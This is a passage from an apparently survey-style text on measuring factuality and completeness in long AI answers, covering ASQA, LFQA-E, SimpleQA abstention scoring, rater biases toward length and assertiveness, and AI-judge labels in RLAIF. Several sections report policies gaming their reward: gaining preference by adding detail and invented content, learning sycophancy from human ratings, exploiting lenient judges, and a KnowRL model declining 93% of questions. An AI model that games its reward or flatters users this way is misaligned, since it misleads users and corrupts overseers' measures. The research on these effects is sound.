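Filtering out irrelevant claims would keep filler from raising recall at K, but it wouldn't detect missing information. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England whose claims are almost all accurate. It mentions her exclusion from the succession but not how she was restored to it and became queen. Adding ten true, relevant facts about her childhood would raise recall at K without filling that gap.

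### Lists of required content

A measure can detect that gap only if it counts the succession among the facts that belong in the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, define ideal recall as the share of all relevant, correct facts that an answer contains. Nobody has the full set of those facts for most questions, so every practical measure uses someone's list instead.

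Ambiguous questions offer a natural list. "Who ruled France in 1830?" has two main answers, because Charles X abdicated that summer and Louis-Philippe took the throne. ASQA, a dataset that Stelmakh and colleagues published in 2022, collects questions of this kind. Annotators spelled out the different interpretations, gave a short answer for each and wrote a long answer that covers them. (Wu and colleagues later collected their error annotations on answers to ASQA questions.)

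The simplest ASQA score is the share of the short answers that appear in a model's long answer. Preparing the questions takes human work, but scoring then takes almost none. Matching names doesn't establish that the answer is right, though. A reply wrongly claiming that Louis-Philippe abdicated in favour of Charles X gets full marks because it contains both names. ASQA therefore also uses a reading-comprehension model, which tries to answer each clarified question from the long answer alone. Annotators decide what an answer must include, so it gets no credit for an interpretation they missed. The approach is also of little use for questions such as why a famine happened, where completeness depends more on explanation than on interpretations.

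Experts can list the key points an answer should contain, as teachers do when they mark exams. For example, the model answer to a Chinese postgraduate exam question on the types and percentages of white blood cells lists five types with a normal range for each. A marker can count how many of these points a student's answer includes. But experts have to write a new list for every question, and somebody still has to decide whether a student's wording matches a point. The experts may also disagree about what belongs on the list, especially in less settled subjects.

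Simple counting treats all points as equally important. A weighted rubric gives each requirement $i$ a weight $w_i$ and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the answer meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric for Mary I has nine ordinary facts with a weight of 1, and her return to the succession with a weight of 3. An answer that misses only the succession gets 0.90 by simple counting and 0.75 with the weights. Rubric writers can also subtract points for particular errors.

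The rubric writer decides what to require and how much each item matters. If developers use rubrics in training, applying them takes more work than writing them. Checking eight candidate answers against twelve requirements takes 96 decisions per question, although a judge can make several at once.

Li and colleagues generate their lists automatically. For each question, they sample eight answers from the base model, which is the model before this training. They extract the claims, check them against Wikipedia and keep the supported ones, leaving out duplicates and unimportant details. A new answer can be consistent with each item, contradict it or omit it, and recall is the share of items it is consistent with. This is much cheaper than hiring experts, but the list can include only claims that the base model made. If all eight sampled answers omitted Lake Ontario, an answer naming the other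 four Great Lakes would count as complete.

Even a perfect list of required content can't catch errors about things that aren't on it. Answer A names four of the five lakes, so its recall is 0.8, but its mistaken inclusion of Champlain may go undetected because Champlain isn't on the list. Li and colleagues also compute precision, but only over the listed items that the answer addresses, so Answer A could still score 1.0. They therefore add a separate model that estimates whether each of an answer's claims is true. Any list of required content needs a check like this, because an answer could cover every item and then invent the depth of each lake.

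### LFQA-E: comparing answers with a reference

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tests whether general-purpose judges and reward models can pick the better of two long answers when given a reliable reference. It contains 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons across 15 topics, from engineering to law. The 1,026 English questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the 592 Chinese ones come from exam papers.

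Each question has a reference answer. Teachers and professors wrote the references for the exam questions, and the researchers used the top-ranked reply for the Reddit questions. Two people with relevant expertise checked that each reference covered everything needed, and the researchers discarded the reference if either objected. To make the comparisons hard, the researchers paired human answers with similar grades or votes and generated other answers with two models of similar ability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo.

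Annotators extracted the key information from the reference, looked for it in both answers, and picked the more informative and complete answer or declared a tie. Two people judged each comparison, and their agreement was about 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each judgment took about seven minutes, so one pass through the whole set would take about 850 hours, which explains why such tests are rare.

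The table gives the average accuracy over the two languages, with and without the comparisons that people had labelled as ties.

| Evaluator | Type | All comparisons | Ties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with doctorates | Human | 79.9% | – |
| GPT-5 | AI judge | 62.5% | – |
| o1-mini | AI judge | 60.9% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | AI judge | 57.5% | 63.9% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-14B | Reward model that reasons in writing | 59.5% | 62.8% |
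| Skywork-Reward-Llama | Reward model with a single score | 54.0% | 57.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma | Reward model with a single score | 52.2% | 55.4% |
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the reference | 52.6% | 55.7% |
| Answer length | Simple baseline | 47.7% | 49.8% |

The two ordinary reward models did about as well as counting the words an answer shares with the reference. Their scores were low partly because they give each answer a precise number, so they almost never rate two answers as tied. But even with ties removed, they scored 55% to 58%, where random guessing would score 50%. AI judges could declare ties but seldom did so correctly. Among the judges whose results on ties Fan and colleagues report, GPT-4o did best, recognising 9% of the English ties and 15% of the Chinese ones.

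Most of the mistakes the researchers examined from o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 were failures to identify the key points or to penalize irrelevant and incorrect information. Breaking the answer into facts didn't necessarily fix this. FineSurE, a method similar to FActScore, reached only 45% using GPT-4o, 12 points less than GPT-4o reached when it compared the answers directly.

These results are a reason for caution when evaluators compare long answers of similar quality. The researchers chose such answers, so the results don't establish that reward models miss large differences in quality. The Skywork models were also given the reference, and this unfamiliar format may have hurt them because reward models of this type normally learn from a question and an answer alone. Newer judges may well do better than GPT-5. Training also helped a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which went from 61%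 to 69% on the English comparisons after reinforcement learning on the benchmark's questions without their labels. Because annotators gave one verdict on accuracy and coverage together, LFQA-E can't show which of the two an evaluator neglected.

### Short answers and the option to abstain

Questions with one short answer avoid most of these difficulties. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 questions, each with a single undisputed answer. An AI judge compares a reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Amatya and colleagues graded the same replies with two different judges, and no model's SimpleQA accuracy changed by more than half a percentage point. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions and allow looser answers, switching judges changed up to a third of the labels.

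The main difficulty with SimpleQA is how to count the questions a model declines to answer. Researchers report accuracy over all questions, accuracy over attempted questions, or F, the harmonic mean of the two. Amatya and colleagues tested a model before and after training with KnowRL, a method that rewards a refusal more than a wrong answer, on 500 SimpleQA questions:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
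| Questions declined | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers | 9 | 2 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| F | 1.9% | 0.7% |

KnowRL reports accuracy on attempted questions. By this measure, the model's score nearly tripled, although it gave seven fewer correct answers. Its wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, so it did become less misleading. Whether that makes it better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

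Accuracy on attempted questions favours refusing, while F gives weak models a reason to guess at nearly everything. F has the same form as F1 at K, so an attempt raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F. For a model with an F of 1.9%, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. Reporting the shares of correct, incorrect and declined questions is more informative than either measure.

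Factuality scores for long answers depend on whether replies with no claims to check are left out or counted as zero. FActScore leaves out refusals, and ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies. Counting these refusals as zero would lower its score from 58% to 50%. Amatya and colleagues tested another model that often gave one-word replies with no claims to check. Its precision was 0.10 with those replies counted as zero and 0.78 without them.

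Short-answer tests can't replace long-answer tests, however. When the answer is a single name, completeness can't be measured separately from accuracy. Short-answer tests also can't detect a pattern that Min and colleagues found in all three systems they studied, which is that facts were less likely to be true the later they appeared in a biography.

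## What human overall ratings respond to

In the earlier example, judges were assumed to notice a false claim 30% of the time, and they mostly preferred the answer that contained it. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides data that give a better idea of how often people actually notice false claims. It also estimates how much each kind of error lowers an answer's overall rating.

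### Ten kinds of error and one quality score

The researchers used 900 texts, most written by four language models and the rest by people. Each was a news summary, a product description or a set of how-to instructions. One group of crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, claims to have abilities a chatbot lacks, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual errors, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. Inconsistency with the request means misrepresenting the material supplied, which is close to unfaithfulness.

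The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, a linear model that drops weak predictors by setting their weights to zero. Each remaining weight estimates how far the quality score falls when that error is present. Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency also lowered the score, but by much less. Four kinds of error got a weight of zero, but these were the rarest, so we can't tell from this data whether raters mind them.

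A low weight on factual errors could mean that raters noticed them and didn't much care, or that they didn't notice. The error-checkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the quality raters did not. The error-checkers also gave each text an overall score, and those scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than the quality raters' scores did. Looking for errors first evidently changes how people rate quality, which suggests that the low weight is partly due to raters not noticing errors.

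Unreliable error labels may explain another part. If checkers flag accurate texts and pass false ones, the regression compares two mixed groups, and the estimated weight shrinks. Agreement between checkers was lowest for factual errors, at 0.64, and highest for refusals, at 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Refusals may therefore have a larger weight partly because they are easier to spot.

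Hosking and colleagues also tested whether people can judge factuality separately from other qualities. They sometimes showed raters a text that the same model had written for a different request. Such a text should score lower for relevance but not for factuality, and the instructions asked for factual errors "regardless of what the request said". Raters gave the misplaced text a lower score over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They correctly left its marks for repetition, refusal and formatting unchanged, but they reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first, which then influences their answers to the specific questions.

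### The effect of an assertive tone

In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to the models to vary the tone of 1,500 texts. The four instructions were to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic; to answer authoritatively and persuasively; to use simple language; and to use complex language. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the texts for comparison. The table gives the share of texts with each error, excluding refusals.

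| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in the authoritative texts and the most in the cautious ones. The authors marked the fewest in the cautious texts, partly because these were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowdworkers marked errors at 57% of the authors' rate in cautious texts, 21% in texts with no special instruction and 9% in authoritative ones.

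These ratios only roughly estimate how often the crowdworkers noticed errors. The crowdworkers' figures combine several people's votes, so they can miss an error that one person spotted, and some of the flags may be wrong. The authors weren't neutral judges either. If they spread their 300 texts evenly over the five styles, each of their rates is based on about 60 texts and at most 15 errors, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% means little. The gap between the authors' rates and the crowdworkers' is much larger, though. A ratio of 21% is also below the illustrative 30%, even though these crowdworkers were told to look for errors.

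Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall ratings, at 0.68 compared with 0.53 for complexity. This may be because good answers sound more assertive. Raters were also asked how "assertive and persuasive" a text was, and a persuasive answer is close to a good one by definition. The hidden instructions give somewhat better evidence of cause and effect, because they were used to change the tone. Authoritative texts got slightly higher quality scores than the default, and cautious texts got the lowest. However, the cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters dislike refusals.

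If raters reward assertiveness, training on their ratings could make models more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in other ways too.

It is unclear how far these results apply to factual questions. The raters were crowdworkers and the models date from 2023. The errors that remain in newer models may be rarer, harder to spot or both. The how-to requests resemble questions, but the summaries and product descriptions don't. The ten errors also don't include incompleteness. Refusal is its extreme case, but the weight on refusals doesn't show how raters treat a partial answer, such as one that names two of the five Great Lakes.

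### Experts comparing long answers

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) looked at completeness in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. They hired 13 experts in seven fields, from biology to law, to compare pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. Each pair had a popular human answer and either a less popular one or one written by GPT-3. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice.

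The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 by crowdworkers who had judged answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions using web searches. Experts mentioned factuality in 36 explanations, and crowdworkers did so in 20. Completeness was a deciding factor 12 times for experts and 6 times for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers were more likely to decide based on conciseness or specific detail, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject. But the most common deciding factor in both groups was how easy the answer was to follow, and it came up equally often in each.

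One question was why people go bald on top but keep hair at the sides. The expert preferred an answer that gave hormonal and environmental causes to one that offered a single theory, and noted that both left out genetics. A crowdworker could have seen that the first answer gave more causes, but would have needed some knowledge of baldness to notice that both left out genetics.

The comparison between the groups does not isolate the effect of expertise, because they judged different questions and answers from different systems. The crowdworkers' explanations were optional and about a third as long, which left less room to mention factuality. As Hosking and colleagues point out, people's stated reasons may also differ from what swayed them.

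Experts also disagreed with one another. When two or three judged the same pairs of answers, agreement ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues attribute this to experts weighing the attributes differently, and conclude that an overall score for answer quality is "not meaningful". That conclusion seems too strong, since two experts picked the same answer about 80% of the time.

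Picking the longer answer matched the experts' preference 68% of the time, compared with 69% for a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on thousands of human preferences. On such data, a reward model could do nearly as well by measuring length alone.

### Completeness, length and stated priorities

The preference data from Jahan and colleagues allow a direct comparison of completeness and factuality. They scored the answers in a sample of 5,074 comparisons on nine attributes, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer people preferred. It correctly predicted 68% of the comparisons it hadn't been fitted to.

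| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

Suppose two answers are equal in everything except completeness, where one has the lowest score (1) and the other the highest (5). The weight of 0.41 implies that people prefer the more complete answer 84% of the time. If they differ only in factuality, and by as much as possible, people prefer the more factual one just 51% of the time if its scale runs from 0 to 1, or 55% if it runs from 1 to 5. (The paper's description leaves the scale unclear.)

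The true weight on factuality is probably higher than estimated. The factuality scores came from VeriScore, which often rejects true claims, and such noise pulls a weight towards zero. An AI judge scored coherence, completeness and relevance, and such scores tend to overlap, which makes their separate weights unreliable. For example, the weights imply that people prefer irrelevant answers, which is hard to believe. About 70% of the sample came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where readers may vote without checking anything. With these reservations, the result fits what Hosking and colleagues found for factuality and suggests that completeness counts for more.

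In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed how 1,396 people rated 29,347 chatbot answers in late 2023. Beforehand, participants had rated the importance of "factual and informative" answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average, almost as high as helpfulness at 89.6. Yet among answers to the same prompt, length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

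Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. Longer answers may be more informative, but the survey didn't separate the two qualities or check whether the answers were true. Someone who cares about accuracy can still reward length if length is one of the signs they use to judge accuracy.

Raters don't always prefer longer answers. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem. In the data for *Peering Through Preferences*, preferred and rejected answers had the same average length (49.5 words), perhaps because all the answers were fairly short.

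### Grades and direct choices

*Peering Through Preferences* compared annotators who graded answers one at a time with others who chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The two groups disagreed on 59% of 500 comparisons.

Most of the disagreement involved ties. In 45% of comparisons, one method produced a winner and the other a tie, while the two methods produced opposite winners in only 14%. But when both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

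Annotators who used the same method also disagreed with each other. One annotator's choices matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting cases where only one side called a tie as half a match. Under the same scoring, the grades and the direct choices matched 63% of the time. Ordinary disagreement between people could therefore account for much of the mismatch between the methods, although the comparison of methods combined several annotators' judgements, which should have removed some of that disagreement.

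It is also unclear whether grading answers or choosing between them gives more weight to truth. The paper's abstract describes a case in which annotators graded denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when choosing directly. In a detailed example in the appendix, however, annotators who chose directly favoured the denser answer, while those who graded it marked it down for ignoring the instructions.

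Which system looked better still depended on whether people graded answers or chose between them. The researchers trained one reward model on an AI judge's grades and another on its direct choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people chose between answers, the model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on grades by 5.3. When people graded answers, the model trained on choices gained 4.3 points and the one trained on grades 5.0. A developer who trains and tests with the same method may therefore overestimate the improvement.

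### Would better raters solve the problem?

Hosking and colleagues think trained, motivated annotators could fix part of the problem. This should help most where raters fail to notice errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people judge accuracy when that is their only task and they can search the web. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, recruited 475 people online to judge 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models.

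| Who judged | Agreement with careful reference labels |
|---|---|
| One person, first round | 75.1% |
| Majority vote, first round | 80.6% |
| One person, later round | 82.7% |
| AI rater with web search | 87.7% |

Even with a direct question and a search engine, a typical rater misjudged about one sentence in four. Raters in the later round came from the same pool and had more practice by then, but they also spent about 4.6 minutes per sentence instead of 2.4, so the improvement may come from time as well as skill. At the slower pace, checking a 20-sentence answer would take about an hour and a half.

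AI assistance had mixed effects on human raters' accuracy. On the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least reliable, search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose where the verdict was right and fell where it was wrong. In the later round, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

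This is good evidence that practice, time and the right tools help people find errors, but it doesn't show that those people would give errors more weight in an overall rating. The explanations Xu and colleagues collected from experts suggest they might, but a proper test would have experts and crowdworkers rate the same answers.

In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (Sachdeva, Song and colleagues, 2024), experts marked errors in GPT-4's answers and popular Reddit replies, and preferred GPT-4's answers 81% of the time. GPT-4 also had better overall error scores, so the experts' preferences broadly matched their error marks, but this doesn't show how much each kind of error affected their choices. Both sets of answers scored well on factuality and poorly on completeness, which suggests that a rating scheme that counted only false statements would miss much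 of what experts find wrong. Even the experts' preferences were inconsistent, with agreement averaging 0.36 and close to zero in physics.

The other remedy is to collect a separate label for each kind of error. Good layout or length then can't outweigh the factuality label in the final score, unless the developer's rule for combining scores allows it. But raters can misjudge factuality even when they label it separately, as did the crowdworkers who trusted authoritative texts and those who found more false statements in texts that were merely off topic. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that crowdworkers' marks on specific errors vary in quality even when the workers have passed a qualification task. The close correlation between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, could also reflect a general impression that affects both scores, or raters who rightly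 find incorrect answers unhelpful.

Separate labels prevent raters from giving too little weight to errors they have noticed, while training, time and evidence help them find errors they would otherwise miss.

Paying skilled people to check everything is expensive, so Jain and colleagues split the work between an AI rater and people. They used the AI rater's verdict when at least about 62% of its repeated attempts agreed, and sent the other 280 sentences to people, who were given search results and quoted evidence. The combined labels were 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI rater alone.

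## AI feedback with one helpfulness label or several

The AI rater in Jain and colleagues' study judged one sentence at a time and could search the web. An AI judge that supplies preference labels for training often compares two whole answers without searching the web and returns one verdict. In 2024, researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent measured how training on such verdicts affects correctness.

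### Better liked and less often right

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, started with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trained it further in Chinese and English. They collected 18,500 prompts with nine answers each and had GPT-3.5 compare the answers in pairs. GPT-3.5 produced its reasoning before scoring and compared each pair in both orders. People then checked 500 pairs from each main category. The table shows how often they agreed with GPT-3.5 when it compared answers directly and after a repair described below.

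| Type of prompt | Direct comparison | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | unchanged |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Others, including reasoning and summaries | 57% | unchanged |
| All | 59% | 68% |

On multiple-choice questions, the judge did no better than chance. Li and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-3.5 couldn't solve all the problems itself and struggled to follow the full procedure of solving the problem, checking both answers and then scoring them. It tended to give higher scores to answers with more detail and a more appealing style.

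The reward model's test results didn't reveal this. It matched the judge's verdicts on 85% of held-out pairs, but people agreed with only 59% of those verdicts. If the reward model's disagreements with the judge were unrelated to the judge's errors, it would rank only about 56% of pairs the way people did. The 85% also suggests that the judge's errors followed a pattern, since a model can't learn to predict random ones. That fits Lambert's rule of thumb that AI labels have less noise than human ones but more bias.

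The researchers then trained a policy on this reward. Annotators assessed answers to 240 Chinese prompts, 20 in each of 12 categories, without knowing which model had written which answer. They marked each answer as satisfactory or not, and said whether they preferred it to the original model's answer. A satisfactory answer had to be honest, harmless and effective.

| Policy | Satisfactory answers | Preference win ratio against the original |
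|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.9% | – |
| RLAIF, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| RLAIF, middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| RLAIF, late | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| With repaired labels, middle | 65.0% | 56.9% |

By the middle of training, people preferred the new answers, but the share of satisfactory ones had fallen by 4.58 percentage points, from 151 answers to 140. In the individual cases the researchers reviewed, the policy's gains came mostly from adding detail and polish to answers that were already satisfactory. The extra detail also introduced faulty reasoning and invented content. For example, when asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the policy added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately, and the annotators marked the answer unsatisfactory.

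The evidence is weaker for knowledge questions. In the "open question" category, 19 of 20 answers were satisfactory both before and after training, and in the "knowledge" category the number rose from 9 to 10. But 20 prompts per category are too few to rule out a modest decline. The losses came from classification, extraction, rewriting, summaries, reasoning and multiple choice. Open questions clearly show the effect of style, because the policy's win ratio was 85% with no change in the number of satisfactory answers.

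The policy also did worse on standard tests. Its average score across two sets of exam questions, a mathematics test and a coding test fell from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps. Stopping earlier would have avoided most of this drop, since the best earlier checkpoint scored 47.1.

### Checking answers before comparing them

The repair applies to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which have known answers. It has three steps:

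1. The judge compares each answer's final result with a reference and labels it right or wrong.
2. A right answer beats a wrong one. Two wrong answers tie, and the reward model learns nothing from the pair.
3. When both answers are right, the judge compares their reasoning, with attention to the correctness of each step.

This puts correctness first and uses other qualities only to rank correct answers, like the lexicographic rule for combining scores. It raised the price of labelling all nine answers to a prompt only from 0.32 to 0.35 yuan, while human labels cost 6.3 yuan for a single pair.

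The policy trained on the repaired labels gave 156 satisfactory answers, a gain of 2.08 points over the original model, and people still preferred its answers overall. Its average on the standard tests was 47.3 both before training and after 360 steps, though it too declined with much longer training.

A gain of five answers in 240 could easily be chance. The researchers had also added 1,000 training pairs about harmful requests, and the number of satisfactory safety answers rose by two. The difference from ordinary RLAIF, 156 satisfactory answers to 140, is more convincing. Multiple choice improved most, from 12 satisfactory answers to 15, while mathematics stayed at 5 despite much better labels.

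Open questions kept their original labels because the first step compares a final result with a reference, and an essay has no such result. The 78% for open questions also measures agreement with people, who may share the judge's preference for detail. Li and colleagues warned that even GPT-4, then the most capable model, would solve only part of the problem, because AI judges can't check every detail of a long answer.

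### AI labels compared with human labels

The Tencent study had no policy trained on human labels, so it can't show that AI labels were worse. Lee and colleagues compared policies trained on AI labels (RLAIF) and human labels (RLHF). Evaluators shown answers from both preferred RLAIF 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. The difference between the policies wasn't statistically significant on either task.

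These results don't contradict Tencent's, because the evaluators ranked answers by overall quality, and by that measure the Tencent policy improved too.

Lee and colleagues examined accuracy in summaries on a small scale. In some cases the RLHF policy invented plausible details when the RLAIF policy didn't. One RLHF summary gave the poster's age as 20, which the original post neither stated nor implied. But when annotators ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy wrote which, the scores did not differ significantly. Seventy examples are enough to detect only a large difference. Judges can also check a summary against the source text in front of them, which is easier than checking claims about the world.

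Lee and colleagues' judge, Google's PaLM 2 L, agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, slightly more often than people agreed with each other (73% to 77%). But the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been very confident, which may have raised its agreement rate. On helpful dialogue, which had no such filter, the best agreement was 69%. More detailed instructions raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.4% but made almost no difference on dialogue. The judge's size mattered more, as the smallest PaLM 2 model reached only 63% on summaries.

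A reward model may also lose some of the information in the judge's grades. When the smallest judge graded answers directly during training, evaluators preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time over one trained with a reward model that had learned from the same judge. Lee and colleagues suggest this could also happen because a reward model goes out of date as the policy's answers change.

### Do stronger judges still favour detail?

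GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are several generations old, so their error rates don't describe current judges. Newer judges do well on narrow questions of fact. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a judge marked individual facts with 92% accuracy in short answers and 94% in long ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of models, prompts and rating scales, which classified answers correctly 96.5% of the time on average.

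The remaining errors could still matter in training. On one group of answers where the judges nearly all agreed, some judges erred only by accepting wrong answers and others only by rejecting right ones. Longer prompts made the judges stricter, lowering the paper's leniency rate from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long one. A policy can learn to produce the kinds of wrong answers a lenient judge accepts, even if they were rare at first.

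Overall comparisons are harder. On LFQA-E, even GPT-5 was often wrong about which answer was better when the two were similar in quality. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Curriculum-RLAIF* that labels from Llama 3.3 70B became less accurate on pairs where human annotators had been less confident. The human labels are probably less reliable on those pairs too, which would explain part of the drop. But such pairs are common in training, because two answers sampled from the same model are often similar in quality.

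A preference for detail may also come from the judge's instructions. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a helpfulness prompt that lists relevance, depth of insight, practical utility and clarity, but not accuracy, which has its own prompt. A judge that follows the helpfulness prompt may therefore favour the more detailed answer, whether or not the details are true.

The bias can reverse when the judge has a reference answer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used an AI judge to grade answers about Korean statutes, and the judge agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It was too strict overall, mainly because it rejected good answers that gave more specific detail than a short official reference. But it also often accepted generic answers that left out a necessary detail, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

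More recent AI judges can detect a missing point, but their scores also depend on how heavily they penalise it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), one answer to a Thai bar exam question reached the right conclusions but didn't cite the section containing the decisive exception for good faith. All three AI judges, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the omission and gave the answer 5.5 or 6. The three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8, so there was no agreed human standard for how heavily to penalise the omission in this answer.

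Long answers with invented content remain a risk. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three models on the written part of a Polish legal exam. The longest answer was over 3,500 words long and cited legal provisions that don't exist. The examiners commented that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". An AI judge's grades differed substantially from the examiners' grades.

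The labels used to test judges can also be biased towards length. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a benchmark question whose correct answer was "no". The benchmark labelled that answer 2 and a long, irrelevant one 4, so a judge that favours long answers would be marked correct on this item.

Newer judges, then, are good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when asked to judge correctness. It is less clear how often they still prefer a detailed or confident answer to a correct one when giving an overall verdict. A direct test would use pairs in which the more detailed or confident answer is wrong, but these results come mostly from other kinds of tests.

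### A preference model for each attribute

If judges do better on narrow questions, developers could ask several narrow questions and combine the results. Williams had GPT-3.5 compare answers on a dozen principles, including factuality, relevance, detail, conciseness and helpfulness itself. Each prompt covered one principle, which the judge was to consider "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". Williams then trained a separate preference model on each set of labels and used a scalarization rule to combine the models' scores into one reward.

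Completeness was not among the principles. Detail is the closest, but a judge of detail should favour the padded version of Answer B.

For the weighted sum, Williams used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted human preferences. The weights showed that people tended to prefer the more sycophantic answer, meaning the one that flattered or agreed with the user more. A developer who doesn't want to train for sycophancy can set its weight to zero, although the combined score then predicts people's choices slightly less well. The preference for sycophancy would have been much harder to find and remove with a single overall label.

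Williams compared the method with two baselines. One was a single preference model trained on overall choices that GPT-3.5 made using general principles from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*. The other used 12 preference models, all trained on overall choices, because averaging several models can improve predictions even when they all measure the same thing. Williams reports that separate attributes outperformed the standard baselines. Combined attribute scores from GPT-2-medium predicted human preferences slightly better than a single score from Llama 2 7B, which has about 20 times as many parameters.

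Crowdworkers then chatted with pairs of policies and chose between two replies at each turn, giving more than 4,200 judgements for each pair. They preferred, by a large margin, the Llama policy trained on separate attributes to the one trained on a single score. When the separate scores came from GPT-2-medium instead, the two policies did about equally well.

GPT-4 also preferred the policies trained on separate attributes, but their advantage shrank as the models grew, so the method may help today's much larger models less. GPT-4 couldn't declare ties, and its win rate for the Llama policy was about the same as the human wins and ties combined. Williams takes this as a sign that GPT-4 can reasonably substitute for human judges. It could equally mean that GPT-4 overrated the policy, since splitting the ties evenly would count only half of them as wins.

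Williams found that the choice of scalarization rule made little difference in training, but tested only policies based on GPT-2-medium, with GPT-4 as the judge. Stronger policies might exploit the differences between rules better.

The human comparison also doesn't show why the separate attributes helped. The rival policy used a single preference model, so some of the advantage may have come from combining 12 models. The win rates don't show whether the policy became more factual either, because the Tencent policy also won more comparisons while giving fewer satisfactory answers. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* that rewarding a quality such as natural-sounding speech can improve that quality in particular, but they didn't test factuality or completeness separately.

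### Faithfulness and completeness in long documents

*LongReward* uses questions about long documents, so the AI judge can check each answer against the document. The judge scores the answer from 0 to 10 on each of helpfulness, logical consistency, faithfulness and completeness, and the reward is the average of the four scores.

To score faithfulness, the judge splits the answer into factual statements of about one sentence each and skips phrases that state no facts. For each statement, software retrieves the five most relevant short passages from the document. The judge then decides whether they support the statement fully ($a_i = 1$), partly ($a_i = 0.5$) or not at all ($a_i = 0$). With $n$ statements, the score is

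$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{10}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

An answer with seven fully supported statements, two partly supported ones and one unsupported one scores 8.

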